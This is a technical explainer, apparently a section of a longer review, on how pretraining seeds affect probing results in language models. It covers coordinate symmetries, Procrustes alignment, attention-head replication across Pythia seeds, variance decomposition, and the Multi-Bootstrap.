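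In the toy model from the first section, the vector for "barked" was (2, −1, 0.5). After the rearrangement it is (0.5, 2, −1). The old probe's verb weights were (1, 0, 2), and a probe fitted to the new network would have verb weights of (2, 1, 0). The new probe's scores for "barked" would still be 0 for noun, 3 for verb and 1 for adjective. But the old probe's scores on the new vector are 2.25 for noun, −1.5 for verb and −2 for adjective, so it predicts that "barked" is a noun. The two verb directions are 66 degrees apart, although the networks behave identically.

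Training is equally likely to produce any arrangement of the same coordinates. The initial weights are drawn from the same normal distribution at every position, so a set of initial weights and its rearranged copy are equally likely starting points. If both are trained on the same data, the copy ends up as a rearranged version of the original. The argument holds only approximately for rotations, which blend coordinates instead of reordering them, because some transformer operations, such as the rescaling of each coordinate after normalisation, act on coordinates one by one.

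This also explains why models with the same initial weights end up more alike. They start with the same arrangement, and training on nearly the same data doesn't erase it.

### The angle between unrelated probes

How much disagreement an angle of 80 degrees shows depends on how far apart two unrelated probes would be. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues don't give this chance level for angles between seeds, so the figures below come from a separate calculation, which assumes that the two subspaces point in random directions.

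For two random directions in BERT-Base's 768 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/√768, or 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. Take one direction of length 1 from the first subspace. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, so the part that falls inside a random *k*-dimensional subspace is *k*/768. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore

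$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{768}}$$

For *k* = 17, the number of part-of-speech tags in the Universal Dependencies scheme, the result is about 0.15, or 81 degrees. The OntoNotes part-of-speech task has 51 tags, so its chance angle is smaller. A probe has at most as many directions as labels, which gives these values for the nine tasks:

| Task | Labels | Chance cosine | Chance angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, coreference, question answering | 2 | 0.05 | 87° |
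| Natural language inference | 3 | 0.06 | 86° |
| Topic | 20 | 0.16 | 81° |
| Grammatical relations | 36 | 0.22 | 78° |
| Named entities (beginning and inside of 18 types, plus "none") | 37 | 0.22 | 77° |
| Part of speech | 51 | 0.26 | 75° |
| Semantic tags | 69 | 0.30 | 73° |

The angles above 80 degrees that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured between seeds are therefore close to what unrelated probes would give. For tasks with many labels, they are slightly larger than the chance angle. One possible reason is that the average angle is slightly larger than the angle computed from the root-mean-square cosine. Another is that training favours probes with few non-zero weights, so a probe may use fewer directions than it has labels. With 23 directions, the chance angle would be 80 degrees.

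The 60-degree angle between models with the same initial weights means that, on average, about a quarter of each direction's squared length lies inside the other probe's subspace, since cos² 60° = 0.25. By chance, the share would be about 7% for part of speech and 0.3% for sentiment.

A probe trained on one seed is therefore of little use on another without some adjustment. The same is true of methods that edit a model along a probe's directions. For example, null-space projection removes information such as gender from hidden vectors by deleting the directions a probe uses to detect it. Directions computed on one run would be close to random in another, so deleting them there would leave most of the gender information in place.

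Müller-Eberstein and colleagues write that the way a layer represents a property can "vary substantially" between seeds. This may be true, but the angles between probes don't show it. A network and its rotated copy would also have probes about 80 degrees apart, even though they represent the property in the same way.

### Testing for shared structure

Angles between two tasks' subspaces in one network are easier to compare across seeds than angles between two networks, because a rotation turns both subspaces together and leaves the angle unchanged. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured these angles within networks and found that part of speech and grammatical relations occupy very similar subspaces, while topic overlaps less with the syntactic tasks and more with named entities and semantic tags. If every seed shows this pattern, the seeds share some structure even if their coordinates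 are rotated relative to one another.

A more direct test is to rotate one network's space onto the other's and then transfer the probe. The researcher runs the same text through networks A and B and collects their hidden vectors in two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with one row per token. She subtracts the mean of each column and then looks for the rotation *Q* that brings *X* as close as possible to *Y*. (Strictly, *Q* may also include a reflection.) This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

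$$Q \;=\; \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F \;=\; UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } X^{\top}Y = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

If the alignment is good, a vector *x* in A and the matching vector *y* in B satisfy *y* ≈ *xQ*. A probe with weights θ on network A then becomes a probe with weights *Q*ᵀθ on network B. She tests it on labelled words from B that she didn't use to find the rotation or fit the probe.

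The score needs three comparisons. A probe fitted directly to B shows the best result she can expect, and A's probe without the rotation shows what happens when the coordinates don't match. The same procedure on two untrained networks shows how much of the transfer comes from word identity alone. If the rotated probe scores almost as well as B's own probe and far above the other two, the networks represent the property in the same form. If it scores much worse than B's own probe, their representations of the property differ by more than a rotation.

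Restricting the map to rotations preserves all distances and angles between vectors, so the map can't strengthen a weakly encoded property by stretching the space. In 768 dimensions a rotation still has 294,528 free parameters, so fitting it requires plenty of text. A general linear map has 589,824 and can also stretch and shrink directions, which makes a good transfer score easier to get and harder to interpret.

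Researchers have used both kinds of alignment, mostly on models that process images. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fits a single rotation between two independently trained models that match images with text. It reports that subtracting the means mainly improves the agreement between individual vectors and has little effect on how the models separate classes. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) fits general linear maps between vision models, including pairs that differ in architecture or training method. It measures retained accuracy, which is the accuracy after mapping divided by the target model's own accuracy. The maps generally worked well, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed.

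*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compares seeds using the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each coordinate in that layer, Li and Ni estimated reliability, the share of the differences between images that would reappear if the network were trained again from a new seed. Reliability averaged 0.003, so a coordinate in one network had almost no relation to the same coordinate in another. After they fitted rotations to align the networks on half of the test images, reliability on the other half was 0.813. Most of the apparent disagreement between seeds was therefore a difference in coordinate systems. Li and Ni didn't transfer probes between the networks, and the result for image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

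*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) fits truthfulness probes to each attention head of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, language models from different families that were pretrained separately. Rotating one model's probe weights towards the other's raises the correlation between the two models to about 0.31. According to the paper, this suggests that the models partly share a representation of truthfulness but express it in different coordinates.

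That conclusion depends on whether the paper measured the correlation on the same probe weights that it used to fit the rotation. Each model has 1,024 attention heads with 128 numbers per head, and a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 free parameters. By a rough calculation, fitting such a rotation to 1,024 pairs of random vectors produces a correlation of about 0.3. So if the paper did not hold any heads back, 0.31 is about what chance would give. Testing the rotation on heads not used to fit it would show whether the correlation is higher than chance.

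The evidence on language-model seeds is indirect. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report angles between seeds, but they compute them without alignment and don't report transfer scores. A full test would need no new pretraining, since MultiBERTs and PolyPythias already provide suitable pairs of models.

### How stable is the depth?

Layer 4 takes layer 3's output as input, so swapping the two would change what the network computes. Unlike with directions, no symmetry makes every depth equally likely, and training could favour a particular depth.

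Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured depth with the center of gravity of the probe's layer weights, Σ *αᵢ i*, where *αᵢ* is the weight of layer *i*. A probe that puts weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 on layers 4 to 7 has a center of gravity of 5.5. They found that this depth varied little between seeds. After about 500,000 training steps, part of speech and the other syntactic tasks had settled in the middle layers, with topic lower and sentiment and natural language inference higher. So the depth of a property can be consistent across seeds even when its directions are unrelated.

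However, the center of gravity is a coarse measure, since a probe that puts half its weight on layer 0 and half on layer 11 would also score 5.5. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues publish the full layer weights for this reason. They note that some tasks draw on both early and late layers at the first checkpoints, and that part of speech draws on a wide range of layers later in training. A stable average is therefore good evidence that the information is in the middle layers, but weaker evidence that it is in layer 5.

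Another comparison uses the network's own weights instead of a probe. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) takes two MultiBERTs seeds and multiplies each model's weight vectors by its table of token embeddings, which gives each vector one number per token in the vocabulary. Any rotation of the hidden space cancels out in this product, and the two models share a vocabulary, so their numbers can be compared directly. The paper correlates each layer of one model with each layer of the other, then pairs the layers one to one to maximize the total correlation. Layers tended to pair with the same-numbered layer in the other model. The comparison covers only two seeds, but it suggests that corresponding layers have similar functions in both.

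Bali and colleagues compared attention heads in a much larger set of runs. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 runs each for models of 2, 4 and 8 layers and five runs each for 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small. For every head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of each other run with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity over a fixed set of prompts, and averaged the similarity of these best matches. This avoids arbitrary coordinates, because an attention pattern links tokens to tokens and every run processes the same tokens.

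In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have a similarity above 0, and the drop to 0.70 is bigger than it may seem. When Bali and colleagues allowed a match in any layer, most heads still matched a head at a similar depth. Heads in the middle layers were more likely to have their best match in a neighbouring layer. Longer prompts lowered the similarity.

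The heads were considerably more stable across seeds when Bali and colleagues trained with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, instead of plain Adam. The residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to and most probes read, was much more stable than the heads. This may partly explain why probes agree on depth even though individual heads vary from seed to seed.

### Five ways for a finding to match

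If two networks contain a similar attention head in different layers, it's unclear whether a finding about the first has replicated in the second. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways a finding can correspond across models. He proposes them for attention heads and circuits (groups of components that work together), but they also suit probing results. The last column gives an example for probes.

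| Correspondence | What the models share | Example for probes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job | Part of speech is readable in every seed |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training | It becomes readable around the same step |
| Positional | It has a similar absolute or relative position | It is most readable in the middle layers |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way | Its subspace overlaps with that of grammatical relations |
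| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the weights or activations | Probes use the same directions |

The results of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues support positional correspondence between BERT seeds, at least for average depth, but not configurational correspondence in the raw coordinates. Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind strictly needed to call two circuits the same. He argues that the other kinds still help, because a match in timing or position makes it more credible that two components are equivalent, and a mismatch may show which design choices matter.

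He tested developmental and positional correspondence on heads that attend to the previous token. Knowing the last word is useful for predicting the next one, so even small models should develop such heads. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), 16 checkpoints per run and sentences from ten English stories. For each head he averaged the attention that every token gives to the one before it:

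$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and *A_h(i, i−1)* is the share of attention that head *h* gives to token *i*−1 when it processes token *i*. A score of 0.75 means that the head gives three quarters of its attention to the previous token.

Heads that attend strongly to the previous token consistently emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in models of all sizes. A single curve fitted to all runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for two models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

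The correlation has the same weakness as the trajectories in PolyPythias, because it mostly reflects a rise that all runs share. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so two seeds whose heads formed at steps 600 and 900 would look the same. His nine runs at 410 million parameters include seeds 3 and 4, the two outliers.

The heads' position in the network was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign that attention to the previous token peaked in the middle layers, and it was lower on average in later layers. When Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the findings about position changed, but those about timing did not.

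Trott measured what these heads attend to but did not test whether the models use them to predict text. He also acknowledges that he deliberately chose a simple kind of head and compared closely related models. He reasoned that if findings didn't carry over between seeds even in this easy case, they would be unlikely to do so for more complex mechanisms.

### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

*Start Making Sense(s)* reports a finding that only partly replicates. The study uses sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the adjective shows whether "lamb" means meat or an animal. People had rated how closely related the two uses of each word are. The researchers measured how well the distance between a model's vectors for the two uses predicts these ratings, using R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain. They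 then looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to the adjective grew as R² rose during training.

The standard Pythia-14M model had two such heads, both in layer 3. The stronger one gave the adjective 76% of its attention on average. Setting the attention weights of both heads to zero lowered R² more than zeroing those of two other heads in the layer, so the first pair contributes to the result.

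The appendix repeats the search for heads on nine other seeds of this model. R² rose sharply at similar checkpoints in every seed, and the strongest head's attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A test of whether the models prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" also showed jumps at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 across the seeds.

The location did not replicate across seeds. The head with the most attention to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. With nine runs, the true share of layer-3 runs could easily be 30% or 70%. Final R² also varied between seeds, and it was low in the standard 14-million-parameter model, at 0.15 compared with 0.52 for the 410-million-parameter model.

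The researchers did not repeat their other tests on the nine seeds. One of those tests separated the adjective from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the standard model, the weaker of the two heads still attended to "friendly", while the stronger one switched to "of", so only the weaker head seems to pick out the adjective itself. It is unknown whether the other seeds have an equivalent head, or what effect switching off the matching heads in those seeds would have.

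The layer split in this study and the one in Trott's experiment probably have the same cause. Both studies use the same nine Pythia-14M runs. The original sentences always place the adjective directly before the noun, and the stronger head in the standard model behaves much like a previous-token head. So the two results shouldn't count as independent evidence that heads change layers between seeds.

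The claim that two heads in layer 3 resolve ambiguous nouns applies to this one trained model. The nine other runs support a looser claim about the training procedure, that it produces a head in layer 3 or 4 that attends strongly to a preceding adjective and whose attention changes most between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

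## Which sources of randomness cause the variation?

Refitting a probe many times averages out the effect of the probe seed, but not the effects of the pretraining seed and the choice of test words. The effect of the pretraining seed can be large. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers to nearly the same loss, and after fine-tuning the best run scored seven times as high as the worst on one test.

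### Adding up the effects

Suppose a researcher has several pretraining runs of one recipe, fits several probes to each, and tests them all on the same words. A simple model of the score of probe *j* on run *i* is

$$y_{ij} \;=\; \mu + A_i + B_{ij} + C$$

Here μ is the average score that the recipe would produce over all possible runs, probes and test sets. *Aᵢ* is the effect of the pretraining seed, *Bᵢⱼ* is the effect of the probe seed, and *C* is the effect of the particular test words, which may be easier or harder than average. *C* has no index because every probe faces the same test set. Each effect averages zero and is independent of the others. With *s* runs and *r* probes per run, the variance of the average score is

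$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) \;=\; \frac{\sigma_A^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{s\,r} + \sigma_C^2$$

Extra probes shrink only the middle term. Extra runs shrink the first two, and only more test words can shrink the third.

Suppose, for illustration, that the pretraining seed contributes a standard deviation of 1 point and the probe seed 0.5 points, and that the test set is large enough that *C* is negligible. The table gives the standard error of the average for several designs.

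| Pretraining runs | Probes per run | Probes in total | Error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across pretraining seeds and 0.5 points across probe seeds, fitting twenty probes on one model leaves an error of √(1 + 0.25/20), or about 1.01 points. Fitting one probe on each of five models leaves an error of √(1.25/5), or 0.5 points. A researcher who fits the twenty probes would see their scores vary by 0.5 points and would report a standard error of 0.5/√20, or 0.11. That is a fair error bar for the artifact (the one model she has), but it is about nine times too small for the pretraining procedure.

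The error from the test set depends on how many words it contains. A test set of 10,000 independent words adds an error of about 0.2 points at 95% accuracy, while one of 48 items adds about 5 points at 85% accuracy. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so the real error is usually larger.

The model treats a hard test word as equally hard for every run. That seems wrong, since two PolyPythias runs with equal accuracy often miss different benchmark questions. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents trained from several seeds and tested on many maps, adds a term for this. It splits the variance into seed, map, the interaction of seed and map (a map can be easier for agents from some seeds than from others) and leftover noise. In a probing study, test words take the place of maps. The interaction averages out over many words, so it matters most for small test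 sets and for claims about individual words.

A researcher who has estimated the variances can use the formula to plan how many runs to do. In the example, a 95% interval of plus or minus 1 point takes five runs, and an interval of plus or minus half a point takes twenty.

### Estimating each part

To estimate the variances separately, a researcher needs more than one probe on at least some runs. In a nested design, each probe belongs to a single run, and probe 1 on run A has no special connection with probe 1 on run B. The spread among probes on the same run gives the probe-seed variance. The spread among the run averages contains the pretraining-seed variance plus what is left of the probe-seed variance after averaging, so she subtracts the leftover:

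$$\hat\sigma_A^2 \;=\; s^2_{\text{run averages}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{within runs}}}{r}$$

With four probes on each run, a within-run variance of 0.25 adds 0.25/4 ≈ 0.06 to the variance between run averages. Subtracting this from the total of 1.06 leaves a pretraining-seed variance of 1.0. The test set does not affect this estimate because it shifts every run by the same amount.

In a crossed design, every level of one factor appears with every level of another. Testing all runs on the same words crosses runs with words. Training a model for every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders crosses the two parts of the pretraining seed. Unlike a nested design, a crossed design can reveal interactions between factors.

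For each test item, Zhong and colleagues scored their fine-tuned BERTs 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then split the expected squared error into a bias term and nested variance terms for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the fine-tuning checkpoint. If half of all models answer an item correctly, the expected error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias and 0.25 is variance. The variance comes entirely from the pretraining seed if five of ten pretrained models always get the item right and the other five never do. It comes entirely from the fine-tuning seed if every pretrained model gets the item right in half of its fine-tunings.

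A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares four variants of one autoencoder design, each trained from three seeds and scored at nine points in training, which gives 108 scores for each of 34 metrics. On two of the benchmark's standard metrics, differences between variants account for only 9% and 10% of the variance, and seeds and training snapshots account for most of the rest. The shares for variants are probably overestimates, because an average over three seeds still contains some seed noise. The paper varies only the autoencoder's seed, so it doesn't measure variation from the language model's pretraining seed.

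### What "three seeds" covers

Many probing papers report a mean and standard deviation over a few seeds but vary only the probe or the data split. Three examples from 2026 state clearly what their seeds controlled, and the seeds did not change the pretrained model in any of them.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked whether language models represent who is meant to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". Using 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, they compared the answers of seven released models with those of probes fitted to the models' activations. The probes usually did much better. To rule out variation in probe training as the explanation, they refitted each probe with three seeds and found a largest standard deviation of 0.064. (The usual sample formula, which divides by two instead of three, gives 0.079.) They tested the probes by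 leaving out one sentence at a time, which involves no random split, so the seeds could affect only the fitting.

This check supports their claim that probe fitting didn't create the gap. A new pretraining run of the same Qwen or Llama recipe might still show a different gap, which varying the seeds doesn't test. The seeds also don't capture the uncertainty from the small test set. Lu and colleagues estimate that separately by resampling sentences, which gives 95% intervals between 0.23 and 0.42 wide.

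In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted probes to 37 checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo-2 1B. One task was to tell apart pairs such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. Each of four seeds split the 200 pairs differently into training and test sets. Average accuracy across layers first reached 70% at step 4,000 for two seeds and at step 7,000 for the other two. The checkpoints were the same for all four seeds, so the difference comes from the probe and its data. Each seed changed both the training and test sentences, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the probe seed from that of the test sample.

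In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 released models represent whether an answer is correct. They used three seeds to control the data splits and the random sampling in one of the comparison methods, and ran significance tests across them. Probe scores varied little for ten of the models, with standard deviations below 0.02. But every seed splits the same questions, and each model comes from one pretraining run.

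The number of models helps more here than the number of seeds in ruling out an accident of one seed. Cho and colleagues found that the best probes needed 2 to 8 dimensions in all 11 models, which come from five families and have 124 million to 14 billion parameters. A pattern that holds in 11 separately trained models is unlikely to come from one seed. Details about a single model are less certain. For example, GPT-2's probe score was highest at three dimensions (0.758), but the score at four was 0.753, and a gap that small could easily reverse in another run.

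Probe seeds are the right thing to vary when the question concerns one particular model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes fitting 100 probes and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. Its error bars show how much the result would change if the selection started from another 100 seeds. A developer who wants a probe for a deployed model needs to know this, and can fit a new probe when a new model replaces the old one. The error bars for the language models in the same figure show the noise from a finite test set, so the lengths of the two kinds of bar are not directly comparable.

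Resampling test items does not measure retraining variance either, because the trained models stay fixed while the items change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which compares separately trained models, makes this point and partially addresses it by estimating the seed variance from training conditions that have several seeds and adding it to the error bars of conditions with only one. Its seeds vary the further training of an existing model, but the method would suit probing. A researcher with a single BERT-sized model could estimate the pretraining-seed variance of her probe on the MultiBERTs and add it to her error bar, if she assumes that results from her own pretraining recipe vary about as much across seeds as theirs do.

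### Yang and Park's 278 runs

The studies above hold the pretrained model fixed. Yang and Park instead varied it, using a world small enough that they could retrain a model on it hundreds of times. This world consists of 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The training text contains statements about the cities from seven geometric tasks, such as `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`. The text never includes the coordinates, so a model has to work out the cities' relative positions from distances, angles and areas.

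One study pretrained 278 six-layer transformers with 128-dimensional hidden vectors, changing only the initial weights and the data order. It then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to take four cities and compute the signed angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. The test mixed cities from both groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

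The final pretraining losses of all runs lay within a 5% band, but their peak accuracy on the mixed questions during fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park count a run as having generalized at all if it scores above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 runs did not reach that level. Only 15 reached 0.30. On new questions of the kind seen in fine-tuning, the median run scored 0.89, and runs that failed the mixed test did as well as many that passed.

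Pretraining loss predicted generalization poorly. The correlation was −0.41, but the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 that generalized best, about what a random choice would give. To remove differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 runs from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same loss. Generalization still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

They also ran a nested design with fine-tuning seeds instead of probe seeds, fine-tuning each of 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs with ten seeds. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining runs and 0.021 between fine-tunings of the same run, so the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance. By the formula above, the estimated average has an error of 0.037 with ten fine-tunings of one run and 0.013 with one fine-tuning of each of ten runs. An earlier set of seven runs had given a share of 90%, but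 Yang and Park had chosen those seven to span the range from worst to best, which inflates the variance between runs.

Two features of these results don't fit the simple additive model. First, the effect of the fine-tuning seed depends on the run. Across fourteen fine-tuning seeds, good and bad runs varied by only 0.03 to 0.05, but one run near the threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. Second, the distribution is lopsided, with most runs crowded near the bottom and a few far above. It would be hard to guess from a standard deviation of 0.036 that some runs reach 0.50. At the rate of 15 in 278, a suite of ten runs would have about a 57% chance of containing no run above 0.30.

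### Predicting the outcome with a probe

Before any fine-tuning, Yang and Park fitted a linear probe to each pretrained model to predict the angle from the hidden vector at the equals sign of a question in the new task. The probe's score on questions within one group of cities correlated at 0.32 with later generalization on the mixed questions, so it explained about a tenth of the variation between runs. The 27 runs with the highest probe scores included seven of the 15 best runs, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

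More conventional probes did worse. Scores for reading the cities' coordinates from the hidden vectors, and other summaries of the geometry, had correlations with generalization between −0.16 and 0.16. A researcher who used coordinate probes to judge which models had a good map of the world would therefore have learned almost nothing about which would generalize.

The angle probe predicted better, at 0.64, when Yang and Park added a penalty that kept the hidden vectors of layer 5 from changing quickly during fine-tuning. Under this penalty, accuracy on the familiar kind of question spread out across the runs, from 0.10 to 0.86. They infer that ordinary fine-tuning lets a model with an unsuitable representation rebuild it to fit the training examples, which hides the difference between runs. The probe measures the representation before this rebuilding, so it predicts better when the rebuilding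 is limited.

### Initial weights and data order

A run could be good because of its initial weights or its data order. Yang and Park took ten seeds, combined the initial weights from each with the data order from each of the others, and trained all 90 combinations in full. Of these, 14 passed the 0.205 threshold and two reached 0.30.

A seed's good score did not carry over when only its initial weights or only its data order was reused. A seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other nine data orders, and of 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other nine sets of weights. The best of the ten seeds averaged only 0.15 when its weights were combined with the other data orders, and 0.18 when its data order was combined with the other weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each higher than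 both of the seeds its weights and data order came from.

This points to an interaction, in which a good run needs a particular pairing of weights and order. However, with ten seeds, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.6 in either direction, so the grid cannot rule out a moderate separate effect of the weights or the order. Each cell also holds a single run, as Yang and Park acknowledge, so an interaction cannot be distinguished from other differences between individual runs, including noise from fine-tuning.

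The result matters for anyone who hopes to split seed variance into separate shares for initial weights and data order. The extra Pythia runs at 160 million parameters vary only one of these at a time, so they can't be used to test whether the two interact. In BERT, probes had more similar subspaces when the runs shared initial weights. That finding concerns directions, so it doesn't conflict with a grid that measures how well models generalize.

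### Transferring a representation between runs

Yang and Park changed the representation directly, because correlations between probes and outcomes can't show that the representation causes the difference. In one experiment they added each city's true coordinates to the model's hidden vectors throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and generalization rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Adding the wrong cities' coordinates left it at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry.

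The transfer test used one of the best runs as a teacher and a bad run as a recipient. The recipient continued pretraining on ordinary text with an extra loss, the squared distance between its layer-5 vectors and the teacher's on the same text. It was then fine-tuned with the extra loss still in place. Two recipients that had scored 0.10 and 0.07 after ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.28 and 0.27. Without the extra pretraining, both scored 0.10 or below.

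As a control, they trained the recipients to copy the teacher's next-token predictions instead of its vectors. The recipients' predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but generalization stayed at 0.07. Models with very similar outputs can therefore still differ in a way that affects later training. When each of 274 runs served as teacher for the same bad recipient, the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalized under the penalty described above.

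The test shows that something in the teacher's layer-5 vectors helps, but not what. The extra loss compares the vectors number by number, so the recipient has to copy the teacher's coordinate system, including the arbitrary arrangement that differs from seed to seed, as well as any useful geometry. The transferred models also remain far below the 0.90 reached by the models that received the true coordinates.

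Yang and Park repeated part of this work on the ten PolyPythias runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned each model on text stating where every person lives and which country each city is in. They then tested the models on people whose country the text never stated, so a model had to combine two facts to name it. Chance was 0.05, and scores ranged across seeds from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million.

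At 160 million parameters, the worst seed scored 0.22 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 after learning to match the vectors of a stronger seed, the teacher, at layer 10 of 12. It scored 0.26 in a control where it matched its own original vectors at that layer, which only limits change. Matching the teacher at layer 2 did no better than that control. At 410 million parameters, two weak seeds rose from 0.28 and 0.37 to between 0.47 and 0.56 when they matched a teacher at layer 20 or 22 of 24.

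The Pythia results are weaker evidence than those from the synthetic world. Yang and Park moved to deeper layers and a weaker extra loss after an earlier attempt at layers 8 and 12 of the larger model did no better than the control. They also chose the teachers by their scores under the penalty that limits change. One of the two teachers at 410 million parameters scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, the same as the weakest recipient in that round, so "strong" and "weak" depend on the fine-tuning method. The ten runs at this size also include the two outliers, which may account for some of the spread between seeds.

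### Why linguistic probe scores can still be stable

Probe scores in PolyPythias varied little across seeds, while generalization in Yang and Park's models varied sevenfold. This is partly because the two were measured differently. Standard probing datasets test a probe on the same kind of sentences it was trained on. Most of Yang and Park's synthetic models also did well on questions like those they were trained on. The large spread appeared on questions that combined cities in a way fine-tuning had not covered.

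The remaining explanations are conjecture. Part of speech and grammatical relations help a model predict nearly every word, so any successful run may have to represent them in an accessible form. Fitting the Americas and the rest of the world together on one map may lower the loss less, so how well a run does this would depend more on chance. A probe is also refitted to each run and can adapt to that run's coordinates and layers, while a fine-tuned model has to start from the representation it already has.

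The synthetic models may also be more sensitive to the seed than ordinary language models. They are far smaller, and their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, five times BERT's. Yang and Park point out that nobody knows whether larger models show the same spread across seeds.

Researchers could test the first explanation directly with existing models. They could train part-of-speech probes on news text for each of the ten Pythia runs of one size, then test them on very different text, such as transcribed conversation. If scores were similar across runs on news but varied on conversation, the stability of published probe scores would depend substantially on the similarity between their training and test sentences.

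## Which statistical tests account for seeds?

A test of a claim about a pretraining procedure has to treat both the pretraining runs and the test words as samples. The Multi-Bootstrap does this by resampling both. It works reasonably well with 25 runs, but with three or five it produces confidence intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small. Permutation tests and t-tests handle a few runs better, although three runs are not strong evidence under any test.

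### The Multi-Bootstrap step by step

The ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. After measuring a probe's accuracy on 1,000 words, a researcher draws 1,000 words from that same set with replacement, so some words appear more than once and others not at all. She recomputes the accuracy and repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the results approximates how much the accuracy would vary across new samples of 1,000 words.

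Sellam and colleagues extend this to the pretraining runs. Suppose the researcher has 25 runs, has fitted a probe to each, and has tested every probe on the same words. Her scores form a table with one row per word and one column per run. Each round of the Multi-Bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Draw 25 runs with replacement. Run 7 might come up three times and run 12 not at all.
2. Draw as many words as the test set contains, also with replacement.
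3. Compute the accuracy of each drawn run on the drawn words, and average over the drawn runs.
4. Store the average.

After 10,000 rounds, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the stored averages is a 95% confidence interval. To compare two recipes, a researcher stores the new recipe's average minus the old one's in each round. The p-value for the hypothesis that the new recipe is no better than the old one is the share of rounds in which this difference is negative.

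In pseudocode, for two recipes whose runs form pairs:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    runs  = draw S runs with replacement
    words = draw N test words with replacement
    diff  = mean(new[words, runs]) - mean(old[words, runs])
    store diff

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the stored diffs
p        = share of stored diffs below 0
```

If the researcher has fitted several probes to each run, she averages over them in every round and does not resample them.

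Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap gives the right distribution of errors when the number of runs and the number of test examples both grow large. The proof covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, and they conjecture that it extends to other well-behaved measures. Many probing papers report macro-F1, which is not an average over examples, so using the Multi-Bootstrap with it relies on the conjecture.

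### Why not resample individual scores?

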